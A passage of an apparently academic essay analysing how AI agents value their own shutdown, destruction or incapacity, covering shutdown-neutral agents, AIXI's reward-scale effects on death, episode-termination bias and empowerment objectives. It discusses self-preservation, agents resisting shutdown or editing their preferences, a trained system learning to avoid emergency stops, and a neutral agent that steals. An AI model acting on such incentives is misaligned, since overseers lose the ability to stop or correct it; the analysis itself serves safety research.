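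A POST-agent would still take care when crossing a road. Its length of life depends only on when it receives the shutdown signal, so a car that wrecks it doesn't shorten its life in this sense. In Thornley's example, a robot can cross at once, with an even chance of achieving 4 or 0 before shutdown, or wait and achieve 3 for certain. It waits, because crossing at once would achieve only 2 on average. The agent can therefore rank accidental destruction and incapacity below staying intact while having no preference about when people shut it down.

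A neutral agent can also be reckless. Suppose an agent making money for its user can earn $1 honestly, with a 1% chance of early shutdown, or steal $2, with a 99% chance. If it isn't shut down early, it makes another $100. Honest work has an expected value of $100 and stealing only $3, but a neutral agent steals, because stealing gives it a dollar more whether or not it is shut down early. Thornley answers that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about the law, since it won't resist.

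Thorstad considers the loss of performance a serious drawback. He describes an experiment in which Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to collect coins on small grids, where pressing a button gave them more time. The agents learned to live each possible length of life almost equally often, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible for each length. But an ordinary agent would usually have pressed the button and collected more coins overall, and the loss grows without limit as we add coins that only a longer life can reach. This loss is hard to separate from the benefit, because the proposal is meant to avoid agents that extend their lives whenever doing so helps their goals.

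The main objection to incomplete preferences is that a money pump can exploit an agent that has them. Suppose an agent holds a ticket for a long life with five paperclips. It has no preference between this and a short life with three, so it might accept a swap. It might then swap the short life for a long one with four paperclips, which is worse than what it started with. An agent that foresaw this might fill the gaps in its preferences to protect itself, and so start to care about when it shuts down.

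Thornley again replies that the agent can plan never to take anything worse than an option it has already turned down, so it would accept the first swap and refuse the second. Some philosophers consider this irrational, because the agent's choice between two tickets then depends on which tickets it held earlier. Thornley answers that engineers need only an agent that can keep to a plan, whether or not philosophers would call it rational. This is a good answer for a designer, but it doesn't show that rationality permits the gaps.

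### Which of these agents satisfy the axioms?

The shutdown-seeking agent satisfies all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, because it maximises the expected value of a utility function that takes only two values. It is therefore a counterexample to the claim that a coherent agent must rank shutdown last.

The indifferent agents are counterexamples too, at least if we describe outcomes as complete histories. Given the agent's beliefs, the corrections are fixed numbers attached to those histories, and the corrected utilities form an ordinary utility function, so Soares and colleagues treat their agents as expected utility maximisers. But if we describe outcomes more coarsely, the correction can change with the situation, and so can the agent's preference between the same two outcomes. Thornley therefore classifies agents with a varying correction as violating the condition that preferences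 don't depend on the available options.

POST-agents violate completeness, so they are not counterexamples to a claim about agents that satisfy every axiom. Thornley notes that their preferences can be complete over the options they face once deployed, since each of these options gives some chance to every length of life. But even then they violate independence. Suppose option X gives an 80% chance of early shutdown with one paperclip and a 20% chance of late shutdown with six. Option Y gives a 20% chance of early shutdown with one paperclip and an 80% chance of late shutdown with five. The agent prefers X, because the options are equal if shutdown is early and X gives more paperclips if it is late.

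Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent gets its chosen option or a longer life with a single clip. If shutdown is late, X gives an average of about 1.8 clips and Y about 2.8, because the single clip makes up more of X's late outcomes than of Y's. The agent switches to Y even though we mixed both options with the same alternative, which violates independence. Agents that violate independence can also be money-pumped, so this agent might have a reason to change its own preferences, and it might then resist shutdown. Thornley expects such changes to be difficult and to take a lot of resources, and thinks that a neutral agent would make them with as few resources as possible and without trying to hide them, which would give people a chance to notice and shut it down.

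## Why does the theoretical agent AIXI treat death as worst on one reward scale and best on another?

The designers in the last section chose how their agents would value shutdown, but nobody chose how AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, values its own death. If its rewards range from 0 to 1, no outcome is worse for it than immediate death. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes immediate death at least as good for it as any other outcome.

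### How AIXI works

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is a reinforcement learning agent, one that learns from experience how to collect as much reward as possible. In each cycle it takes an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. It follows the policy with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards given less weight.

AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more initial probability to environments with shorter programs, and updates these probabilities as percepts arrive. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that another agent may do better than AIXI in a particular environment, but no agent does better on average across all of them, weighted by those initial probabilities. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer could carry out its calculations exactly. In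 *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Leike and Hutter present it as a proposed way to solve artificial intelligence with infinite computing power.

### Probabilities that don't add up to one

Some programs eventually stop producing percepts. AIXI can't leave them out because, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, no algorithm can identify these programs. AIXI's predictions therefore form a semimeasure, which is like a probability distribution except that the probabilities may add up to less than one. For example, an agent might give a 60% chance to a percept with reward 1 and a 30% chance to a percept with reward 0.5, and leave the other 10% unassigned.

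Martin and colleagues propose interpreting the missing 10% as the agent's chance of dying at that step. A policy picks an action only after a percept, so if no percept arrives, the agent never acts again. This interpretation can represent any pattern of risk over time, such as a danger that grows at every step or one that a particular action causes. Wyeth and Hutter call it the mainstream interpretation, but they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They suggest treating it as ignorance instead.

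### Why death is worth zero

Martin and colleagues prove in their Theorem 5 that death is worth exactly as much to an agent like AIXI as being stuck forever in a state with zero reward.

The proof starts with any environment that has missing probability and constructs a twin. Ordinary percepts have the same probabilities in the twin, but the missing probability goes to a new "death percept" with reward 0. Once this percept appears, it repeats forever. The twin's probabilities add up to one, so it is an ordinary probabilistic environment.

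A policy's value is a sum with one term for each percept the agent might receive at each future step. Each term multiplies the percept's reward by its probability and by the weight for that step. The terms for ordinary percepts are the same in both environments. The twin also has terms for the death percept, but these are zero because that percept's reward is zero. In our example, the expected reward at the next step is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.75 in the original environment, and the twin adds 0.1 × 0 = 0. The sums are equal for every policy, so an agent that maximises value behaves the same way in both environments.

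The agent therefore acts as if death had a reward of zero, although nobody has specified a reward for death. It can seek or avoid death without having an explicit concept of it.

### When the agent avoids death and when it seeks it

The next two theorems concern AIμ, a version of the agent that knows its true environment from the start. Using AIμ separates how the agent values death from what it has learned about the risks. Martin and colleagues assume that rewards are bounded and that at least one available action always has a nonzero value.

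An action that leads to certain, immediate death has a value of zero, because every later percept has probability zero. If no reward is negative, no action can have a negative value, so any action whose value isn't zero must have a positive one, and the agent prefers it to certain death (Theorem 7).

Theorem 8 assumes instead that every reward is negative. Any action that gives the agent some chance of receiving another percept then has a negative value. Certain death is still worth zero, so the agent chooses death whenever it can.

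For example, suppose the weights for successive steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. The agent can either live forever with a reward of 0.2 at every step or die immediately. Living is worth 0.2 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 0.2 and dying is worth 0, so the agent lives. If we subtract 1 from every reward, living is worth −0.8 but dying is still worth 0, so the agent chooses death. If we then add an explicit death state with a reward of −1 at every step, dying is worth −1 and the agent again chooses to live.

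| Rewards | Value of living | Value of dying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 per step | 0.2 | 0 | Live |
| −0.8 per step | −0.8 | 0 | Die |
| −0.8 per step, and −1 per step after death | −0.8 | −1 | Live |

### Why adding a constant matters

Adding the same constant to every outcome's utility never changes what an agent prefers. But adding a constant to every reward doesn't add the same amount to every outcome, because an agent receives rewards only while it is alive.

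Let *c* be the constant added to every reward, and let *S* be the sum over all steps of each step's weight times the probability that the agent is still alive to receive a percept. A policy that was worth *V* is now worth *V* + *cS*. If the agent can't die, *S* is 1 for every policy, so every policy gains the same amount and their order doesn't change. This is why Leike and Hutter say that shifting the rewards leaves the best policies unchanged if the environment's probabilities add up to one. If the agent can die, *S* ranges from 0 for immediate death to 1 for certain survival, so raising the rewards favours policies that keep the agent alive for longer. Multiplying every reward by a positive number still preserves the order, because the value of death stays at zero.

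The effect doesn't depend on rewards changing sign. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment in which action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of killing the agent before it receives the reward. With the same weights as before, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent chooses action 1. If we subtract 1 from both rewards, they become 0 and 1, which are still not negative. But always taking action 1 is now worth 0 and always taking action 2 is worth 1/3, so the agent risks death at every step. It is indifferent between the two policies when the rewards are 0.5 and 1.5.

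These agents are all coherent. Wyeth and Hutter show that if we count histories that end as outcomes alongside histories that go on forever, we get an ordinary probability distribution over outcomes, and the agent can maximise expected utility in the way von Neumann and Morgenstern described. The agent that chooses to live and the one that chooses to die have different utility functions. When we changed the agent's rewards, we changed its preferences, even though we seemed to be changing only the units.

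### What "worst" means in this result

Martin and colleagues write that death is the worst possible outcome for an agent with rewards between 0 and 1, and the best for one with rewards between −1 and 0. This is true of immediate death, but only if we allow ties. The agent is indifferent between immediate death and an endless life in which every reward is 0, because both are worth 0. The assumption that some action has a value other than zero excludes such cases.

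A later death isn't the worst outcome, because the agent keeps the rewards it has already received. If it receives a reward of 1 at the first step and then dies, its life is worth 0.5, which is better than living forever on 0.2 per step. So the agent ranks some outcomes where it is destroyed above some where it survives forever. By the definitions in the first section, destruction is neither strictly nor jointly worst for it.

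Making every reward positive would break the tie between immediate death and an empty life, but some late deaths would still outrank some endless lives. Even a harsh explicit penalty for death doesn't prevent this. Suppose the death state gives −100 at every step. If the agent receives 1 at each of its first ten steps and then dies, the penalty falls on steps whose weights total only 1/1024, so the whole history is worth about 0.9. With weights that shrink like this, no finite penalty puts every death below every endless life, unless all rewards are the same.

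The agent will also risk immediate death for a high enough reward, since Theorem 7 covers only actions certain to kill it immediately.

Incapacity is as bad as immediate death only if the incapacitated agent receives no reward. An agent that can no longer affect anything but receives a reward of 1 at every step has the best outcome available to it. If it receives 0.1 at every step instead, it is better off than an agent that dies at once, but worse off than one that receives 1 at the first step and then dies.

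An older definition of AIXI's value function comes closer to ranking destruction last. Leike and Hutter explain that it counts rewards only in timelines that continue forever, so a timeline that ends in death is worth zero, whatever the agent earned before dying. If every reward is positive, every endless timeline is worth more than zero, which makes destruction strictly worst.

This version of the agent gives up a great deal of reward to avoid death. Leike and Hutter describe an environment in which one action gives a reward of 1 and then ends everything, while the other gives a tiny reward followed by zeros forever. The agent takes the tiny reward, so it doesn't maximise the reward it can expect to receive. If it were certain to die eventually whatever it chose, it would value all its options at zero and have no basis for choosing between them. Leike and Hutter recommend the newer definition,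 on which the agent keeps what it has earned, mainly because a computer can approximate the resulting agent more closely. They don't say whether it is reasonable to assume that an environment might end.

### Why survival makes AIXI confident

AIXI, unlike AIμ, has to estimate how dangerous its environment is, and all its evidence comes from steps it has survived. Martin and colleagues compare a risky environment with a safe version of it, in which the percept probabilities are scaled up to total one. In our earlier example, dividing 60% and 30% by 0.9 gives about 67% and 33%, which removes the chance of death.

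Each time the agent survives a step that could have killed it, its belief in the risky environment falls relative to its belief in the safe twin. Only its death would be evidence for the risky environment, and the agent can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step, given the actions it is taking, approaches zero as it keeps surviving, however dangerous the environment really is.

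Suppose a simplified agent initially thinks it is equally likely to be in the perilous environment, with its original rewards of 1 and 2, or in the safe twin. Always taking action 2 is worth 2/3 in the perilous environment and 2 in the twin, for an average of 4/3. Always taking action 1 is worth 1 in either. So the agent takes action 2, although an agent that knew it was in the perilous environment would not. With each step it survives, its belief that it is in danger falls, from 1/2 to 1/3, then 1/5, then 1/9, and after ten steps to 1/1025. If 1,024 such agents were all in the perilous environment, we would expect one of them to survive ten steps, and it would be more than 99.9% sure that it had never been in danger.

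The agent's reasoning is sound given its starting beliefs, because survival is more likely in a safe environment. But an agent for which nothing is worse than immediate death can still take large risks with its life if it has been lucky so far.

AIXI's confidence that it will survive applies only to the actions it takes. Martin and colleagues imagine an agent that can either stay where it is, which is safe, or jump off a cliff and die. The agent never jumps, and staying put is safe in both the true environment and the safe twin, so it can't distinguish the two from experience. It may go on believing that a jump would kill it. Martin and colleagues conclude that AIXI learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal. It would have to survive deadly risks to become sure of its immortality.

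### An agent designed to end itself

Martin and colleagues suggest that designers could use the reward range as a safety mechanism, since it controls how strongly these agents try to preserve themselves. An agent with only negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself until it threatened people. Other proposed tripwires require designers to specify a condition that the agent must not violate, and a highly intelligent agent might find a way around it. This agent would have no reason to get around the mechanism, because pursuing its own goal would trigger it.

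Martin and colleagues call the proposal tentative. They acknowledge that an agent that wants to die would be a safety risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself would be hard. It might, for example, do harm so that people would destroy it, as critics fear a shutdown-seeking system would. Martin and colleagues also warn that AIXI and its relatives are incomputable, so agents that people can build may behave differently.

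Theorem 8 is also limited to deaths that the agent can bring about immediately. Suppose the agent receives −0.8 for each step of ordinary life, and destroying itself requires several steps of preparation at −1 each. With the weights we have been using, two steps of preparation are worth −0.75 in total, which is better than the −0.8 total for living. Three steps are worth −0.875, so the agent would rather live. A more patient agent, whose weights shrink more slowly, would accept a longer plan. Whether the mechanism works may therefore depend on how the agent weighs the future as well as on the sign of its rewards.

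### The same effect in ordinary reinforcement learning

Real reinforcement learning systems often train in episodes, which are separate attempts at a task that end when, for example, a simulated robot falls over. The program usually then starts another attempt and goes on learning, so the end of an episode isn't destruction. But the system may calculate the ending's value in the same way as AIXI calculates the value of death. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, describe the standard method, in which the agent enters a state it can't leave and gets zero reward forever. They found that this method introduced bias into systems that learn by imitating an expert.

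In the method they studied, a second program called a discriminator learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's, and the agent earns rewards for fooling it. One common formula gives rewards that are never negative, so the agent gains by prolonging the episode. In a small example, the expert reaches a goal in two moves, which earn rewards of about 0.3 and 0.48. If each step's reward counts 1% less than the one before, the expert's total is about 0.77. An agent that returns to the start once before finishing gets almost nothing for the move back but earns the 0.3 twice, for a total of about 1.06. Another common formula gives only negative rewards, which encourages the agent to finish early.

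Kostrikov and colleagues also trained a simulated hopping robot with a discriminator that had learned nothing, so the robot received the same positive reward at every step. Without seeing any demonstrations, it still reached about a third of the expert's performance, because staying in the episode was a large part of the task. The same reward formula failed completely on tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, even with 600 demonstrations. They solved this by having the system learn a reward for the final state instead of leaving it at zero, much like adding an explicit death reward to the model of AIXI.

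*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) uses two tests to isolate this bias. In both, the agent can either move back and forth between two states until time runs out or enter a third state, which ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one test and −1 in the other, so the agent should keep going in the first and end the episode immediately in the second. Two implementations of the imitation method matched the expert when rewards were positive but did worse than random behaviour when they were negative. A third implementation succeeded with negative rewards and failed with positive ones.

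The same problem occurs in ordinary reinforcement learning tasks. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding one constant to all rewards can change the best policy if episodes can end. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) warns that agents with negative rewards may learn to end episodes as early as possible, and recommends a penalty for ending the episode or an "alive bonus" for each step that doesn't end it.

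The sign of the rewards matters only because the ending is worth zero. *Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) recommends treating the value of the final state as a setting that designers adjust, and shows that a bad choice can make an agent do the opposite of what they want. For example, if every step gives a reward of 0.2 but designers set the value of ending to 0.5, the agent will end the episode immediately, even though its total reward would keep growing if it continued.

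*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) shows how the bias can affect an agent's response to being stopped. In its experiment, an expert could trigger an emergency stop while a system was working. When training treated the stop as the end of the episode, the system learned to avoid interventions above all else, and its success rate at the task collapsed. This happened even when the researchers set the additional training reward to zero, so that there was no penalty for being stopped, because the system still lost everything it could have earned by continuing.

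The researchers solved this by stopping the episode but still counting the value of the next state, as if the system had continued. This is close to Armstrong's correction for the AI with the detonator, since the system no longer loses the value of carrying on when it is stopped.

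## Can a decision rule put the agent's end or incapacity at the bottom?

How AIXI ranks death depends on its reward scale because of how it adds up rewards. A different way of calculating value might rank death last on every scale. One option is a cautious decision rule, which gives extra weight to bad possibilities. Another is an objective that makes the agent maximize its influence, variety or wealth, with the lowest score when it has none.

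### Maximin needs a ranking to start from

Under maximin, the simplest cautious rule, an agent chooses the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Because the rule doesn't use probabilities, it is attractive under Knightian uncertainty, where people can list the possible outcomes but can't say how likely each one is. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* acknowledges that trying to eliminate the worst-case scenario is tempting in such cases.

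But maximin takes the agent's ranking as given. In the paperclip factory fire, protecting the factory floor keeps the factory running and leaves the agent either intact (10) or destroyed (8), so the worst result is 8. Protecting the server room keeps the agent intact and leaves the factory either running (10) or gone (1), so the worst result is 1. A maximin agent with these utilities protects the floor, even though it may be destroyed. If the agent instead gives 0 to every outcome in which it is destroyed and keeps its other utilities the same, the worst result of protecting the floor becomes 0, so it protects the server room.

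Maximin compares options only by their worst possible outcomes, so an agent that already ranks destruction last will refuse even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it if another option carries no chance. But if every option carries some chance of destruction, and all the ways of being destroyed have the same utility, then the agent is indifferent between all its options, even between crossing an empty road and crossing a motorway.

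The relabelling argument also applies to less extreme rules. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two ways to defend a focus on the worst case: ambiguity aversion, which means deciding as if the probabilities were unfavourable when we can't assign precise ones, and risk avoidance, which means giving worse scenarios more weight. Both require the agent to know which scenarios are worse. Suppose an ambiguity-averse agent thinks its chance of being destroyed is somewhere between 30% and 45%. If it gives survival a utility of 10 and destruction 0, it decides as if the chance were 45%, and its prospects are worth 5.5. If it gives destruction 10 and survival 0, it decides as if the chance were 30%, and its prospects are worth 3.

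### Treating missing predictions as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter study a form of caution that does add something to the ranking. It starts from their suggestion that AIXI's missing probability represents ignorance rather than a chance of death. On this reading, the percepts will continue, but the agent's model doesn't predict what they will be.

On this reading, the agent's beliefs correspond to a set of probability distributions. The earlier agent gave a 60% chance to a percept with reward 1 and a 30% chance to a percept with reward 0.5. Its set contains every distribution that gives the first percept at least 60% and the second at least 30%, with the other 10% going anywhere.

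To let the agent make decisions with a set of distributions, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, a kind of average that doesn't require probabilities to add up to one. For beliefs like AIXI's and bounded utilities, it equals the lowest expected utility among the distributions in the set. If the two percepts in the example are the only possible ones, the expected reward is lowest when the missing 10% goes to the second, which gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If a percept with reward 0 is also possible, the missing 10% goes to that percept instead, and the expected reward is 0.75.

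Their Lemma 12 works out what this implies for histories that stop. Let *x* be a history that stops after finitely many steps, and let *u* be a utility function for histories that go on forever. The rule gives *x* the value

*u*(*x*) = the infimum of *u*(*ω*) over all infinite histories *ω* that begin with *x*.

The value of a finite history *x* is the infimum of the utilities of its continuations, which is the greatest number that none of them falls below. The rule uses the infimum because the missing probability at *x* could go to any continuation, and expected utility is lowest when all of it goes to the worst one. The agent then averages the values of all histories, finite and infinite, using ordinary probabilities.

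So stopping is never better than any way of continuing from the same point. This is true whether the agent likes paperclips, dislikes them, or only wants to look at a blank screen forever, and no designer has to assign a value to stopping. It is the strongest general result of this kind we have seen so far.

The result still allows stopping to tie with another outcome as the worst. Wyeth and Hutter require utility functions to be continuous because otherwise there may be no best policy. Continuity means roughly that events far enough in the future make very little difference. If there are finitely many actions and percepts, a continuous utility function always has a worst continuation, and stopping is equally bad.

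The comparison also covers only histories with the same beginning, so a high reward followed by a stop can still rank above an endless life of low rewards, as it could under the death reading. Only stopping at the start is guaranteed to be as bad as the worst history.

An agent that follows this rule is coherent, because Lemma 12 shows that it maximises ordinary expected utility once we give each stopped history its value. This is consistent with the relabelling argument, which doesn't rule out a derivation with an extra premise that distinguishes stopping from other outcomes. Here that premise is that a stopped history takes its value from its continuations.

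### The perilous environment again

In Wyeth and Hutter's perilous environment, action 1 safely gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but half the time ends the history before the reward arrives. With successive rewards weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and death worth zero, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3.

Under the Choquet rule, stopping is worth as much as the worst continuation. The lowest possible reward is 1, so the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step, and stopping at the start is worth 1 instead of 0.

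Let *V* be the value of always taking action 2. With probability ½, the history stops at once, which is worth 1. Otherwise, the agent gets 2 × 1/2 = 1 and then faces the same situation with half the weight. So *V* = ½ × 1 + ½ × (1 + *V*/2), which gives *V* = 4/3. Always taking action 1 is still worth 1 because its history never stops, so the agent now takes action 2, the risky action.

Wyeth and Hutter state only that the Choquet value is higher than 2/3, but we can calculate it exactly by weighting the value of each possible history by its probability. The agent has a 1/2 chance of stopping before any reward, a 1/4 chance of stopping after one, a 1/8 chance after two, and so on. With the worst continuation included, these histories are worth 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, so the Choquet value is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 1.5 + ⅛ × 1.75 + … = 4/3.

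A third approach is to normalise the probabilities by ignoring the models that have stopped making predictions and scaling up the rest. Here this produces the safe twin from the last section, in which always taking action 2 is worth 2.

| Treatment of stopping | Always action 1 | Always action 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, with zero reward | 1 | 2/3 | Action 1 |
| Worst continuation | 1 | 4/3 | Action 2 |
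| Ignored, with other probabilities scaled up | 1 | 2 | Action 2 |

So a pessimistic rule can make an agent less careful. The rule values stopping by the worst the agent expects after the history stops, but that worst case is a reward of 1 at every step, the same as the safe action provides.

The rule does remove the effect of the reward scale. If we subtract 1 from both rewards, every history loses exactly 1, even one that stops, because its continuations also lose 1. The two policies are then worth 0 and 1/3, and the agent still takes action 2. The death reading gives the same values for rewards of 0 and 1, as expected, because Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two readings agree whenever the smallest reward is 0.

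The Choquet rule also reverses the preference of the agent that preferred death to a life with a reward of −0.8 per step. If the lowest possible reward is −1, the rule values immediate death at −1, so the agent prefers to live.

Wyeth and Hutter also find that, for suitable utility functions, a program can approximate the Choquet value from below, with estimates that only rise towards the true value. This is generally impossible for the standard value function when some rewards are negative. They caution that this computational advantage doesn't directly improve the known results on approximating AIXI.

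### Is the pessimism justified?

Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a stopped history should be read as the agent's death, which limits what a result about stopping can tell us about destruction. If someone smashes an agent's cameras and motors, the agent's model might predict blank observations forever, whatever the agent does. That is an infinite history, so the Choquet rule leaves its value to the utility function, which can rank it anywhere. I think this is the result's main weakness as an answer to our question. The argument for the rule depends on treating a stopped history as a failure to predict, but an agent can predict its own destruction.

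Wyeth and Hutter also deny that ignorance alone justifies pessimism, and suggest looking for a well-motivated way to normalise the probabilities instead. An agent that normalises doesn't rank stopping at all, because it assigns stopping zero probability.

Vanessa Kosoy, who developed a theory called infra-Bayesianism with Alex Appel, defends pessimism in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). An agent can work only with hypotheses simple enough for it to compute, but the world is more complicated, partly because it contains the agent. If the agent spreads all its probability over simple hypotheses, it is certain that the world is simple, which Kosoy calls a dogmatic belief.

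Kosoy's alternative is to let a hypothesis describe only part of the world. For example, a hypothesis about an endless sequence of zeros and ones might be that every second digit is zero, with nothing assumed about the others. This hypothesis corresponds to a set of probability distributions, and the agent prepares for the worst one in the set. If the true distribution is anywhere in the set, the agent's expected utility is guaranteed to be at least as high as the minimum it calculated. Averaging over the set, or planning for the best distribution in it, provides no such guarantee.

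The agent assumes the worst only within each hypothesis. It still assigns ordinary probabilities to the hypotheses themselves, so it can learn that the world is better than it first assumed.

Kosoy's argument is a good reason for an agent to plan cautiously, but the guarantee is about utility, whatever the agent values. An agent that wanted to be destroyed could use the same method to guarantee itself a decent chance of destruction.

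The guarantee also doesn't rule out large risks. *Knightian uncertainty*, an essay that rejects maximising the minimum expected utility, objects that an agent following this rule protects itself against one kind of uncertainty and gambles on the rest. In its example, you face one of two boxes without knowing which, and must choose drawer A or drawer B.

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% lose $1,000, 1% gain $99,300 (average $3) | Gain $2 |
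| Box 2 | 99% lose $1,000, 1% gain $99,500 (average $5) | Gain $10 |

If you have no probabilities for the boxes but trust the odds inside them, the minimum expected gain is $3 for drawer A and $2 for drawer B. The rule therefore picks drawer A, with a 99% chance of losing $1,000. Similarly, the agent in the perilous environment assumes the worst about what follows a stop but is willing to take a 50% risk of stopping at every step.

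Kosoy's theory includes a case in which pessimism has the opposite effect. Suppose someone in the agent's environment can predict what it will do. The agent can adopt a hypothesis under which it receives infinite utility if a prediction is ever false. Since it plans for the worst case, it ignores that possibility and acts as if the predictions will be correct. Kosoy explains that we can replace the infinite utility with an empty set of distributions, which represents something impossible. The minimum over an empty set is infinity, so the result is the same.

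Kosoy uses the empty set for contradictions, not for death. But if someone modelled destruction as a point with no continuations, the same arithmetic would make it the best possible outcome. Wyeth and Hutter's rule ranks stopping lowest only because it adds imaginary continuations after the stop and takes the worst of them.

Pessimism can also make an agent inconsistent over time. Kosoy points out that if the agent updates each distribution in its set separately as evidence arrives, it may abandon the plan it first considered best. Infra-Bayesianism adds extra terms to each distribution to prevent this. Wyeth and Hutter's agent avoids the problem because its calculation is equivalent to ordinary expected utility.

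### Empowerment

We could instead keep the ordinary decision rule and change what the agent wants. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, looked for a single utility function that would suit any organism. They noticed that a bacterium has more options when there is more sugar nearby, as does a chimpanzee with higher social status or a person with more money in the bank. Empowerment measures those options.

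More exactly, an agent's empowerment is the greatest amount of information that its actions could carry into its later observations. Information here is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to distinguish two equally likely possibilities. The formula is

*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*).

*A* is the agent's sequence of actions, and *S* is what it observes afterwards. *I*(*A*; *S*) is the mutual information between them, or how much knowing the actions reduces our uncertainty about the observation. Empowerment is the maximum of *I*(*A*; *S*) over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, so it depends on what the agent could do rather than what it does.

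If every action has one predictable result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, describes an agent on an endless grid that can move in four directions or stay where it is. After one step it could be in any of five places, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. With two steps it can reach 13 places (3.7 bits), and with five steps 61 places (5.9 bits).

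An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same observation has an empowerment of log₂ 1 = 0. Unreliable controls also reduce empowerment. A switch with two positions gives the agent 1 bit of empowerment if it always works, about 0.53 bits if it does the opposite of what the agent chose 10% of the time, and none if it does so half the time.

Empowerment can't be negative, so zero is the lowest possible score. To take account of predators, Klyubin and colleagues suggest assuming that all of an agent's actions have the same effect once it is dead, which reduces its empowerment to zero. In a later survey, also titled *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death and note that maximising empowerment gives an agent a natural aversion to dying.

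So an agent that wants only empowerment must rank destruction and incapacity as tied for worst. This follows from the definition of empowerment, whatever units we use to measure it.

The drawback is that the agent cares only about empowerment. A prisoner who can choose between two cells has 1 bit of empowerment, which the agent would rank above death even if both cells were torture chambers. A choice between two feasts would also be worth 1 bit. If the paperclip factory ran perfectly by itself and left the agent with no way to affect anything, the agent would consider this as bad as being destroyed. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that an agent maximising empowerment won't seek out a state that its designers want unless that state happens to offer a lot of empowerment.

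The measure also counts only influence that the agent can perceive. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on the grid that the agent could push. If the agent could see the box, its five-step empowerment rose from 5.93 bits to as much as 7.79 near the box, because different routes to the same square could now leave the box in different places. If the agent couldn't see the box, its empowerment didn't change. An agent that could launch rockets but never observe any effect would have zero empowerment, the same as a destroyed agent, even though its actions still change the world.

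This ranking also doesn't make the agent avoid all risks to its life. Suppose the agent has 2.3 bits of empowerment in its current state and can take a gamble with an even chance of moving to a state with 5.9 bits and an even chance of being destroyed, which gives 0 bits. The gamble has an expected empowerment of about 3 bits, so an agent that maximises expected empowerment accepts it. Empowerment is also calculated over only a fixed number of steps, so a trap that closes later doesn't affect the agent's score until it comes within that range.

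Klyubin and colleagues sum up their principle as "everything else being equal, keep your options open". For an agent with other goals, everything else usually isn't equal, and destruction is no longer guaranteed to rank last. For example, an agent that gives one point to each bit of empowerment and one point to each paperclip prefers being destroyed with eight paperclips in the world to surviving with 2.3 bits and no paperclips.

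The same problem affects a recent attempt to find empowerment in AIXI. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, study Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions. They show that we can interpret one term in its objective as a form of empowerment, and argue that such agents would therefore seek power for its own sake as well as for future reward. But the objective still includes reward, and the empowerment term alone doesn't prevent a large enough reward from outweighing a loss of influence.

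The agent's ranking also depends on whose empowerment it maximises. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) applies the measure to a person who shares an environment with a robot. It scores each state by how much information the person's actions could transmit to future states, without assuming anything about the person's goals. A robot that maximised this score would rank the person's incapacity last. The robot's own destruction would lower the score only if it left the person with less influence.

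### Maximising the variety of future paths

Empowerment rewards an agent for being able to do many things. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022) propose that agents want to actually do many things. Under their maximum occupancy principle, an agent tries to make its future sequence of actions and states as varied as possible. It has no goals such as food or money, and it eats only so that it can keep moving.

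Entropy measures variety here. It is high when many possibilities are about equally likely and zero when only one is possible. The agent's score at each step is *α* times the entropy of its choice of action plus *β* times the entropy of the state that follows. The weights *α* and *β* set how much each kind of variety counts, and later steps count for less.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues model death as a state the agent can never leave, where the only action is "stay". Both entropies are then zero forever. Entropy can't be negative, so no outcome can score lower than death.

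For example, suppose only the variety of actions counts, with *α* = 1, and each step counts 10% less than the one before. An agent that always chooses among nine moves with equal probability scores ln 9, or about 2.2, at each step, for a total of about 22. With two moves, its total is about 6.9. A dead agent scores 0, but so does a living agent that never has more than one possible move, so death is only tied for worst.

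Incapacity, however, can score very well. An agent whose nine buttons have all been disconnected can still choose among them as evenly as before and score the same 22. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested a related case, a "noisy room" where the agent moved at random whichever action it chose. Agents that valued variety in states could be drawn to this room, and the attraction grew with *β*. More far-sighted agents spent less time there because they couldn't reliably reach food from it. An empowerment-maximising agent would assign little value to such a room, since its actions have no predictable effect there.

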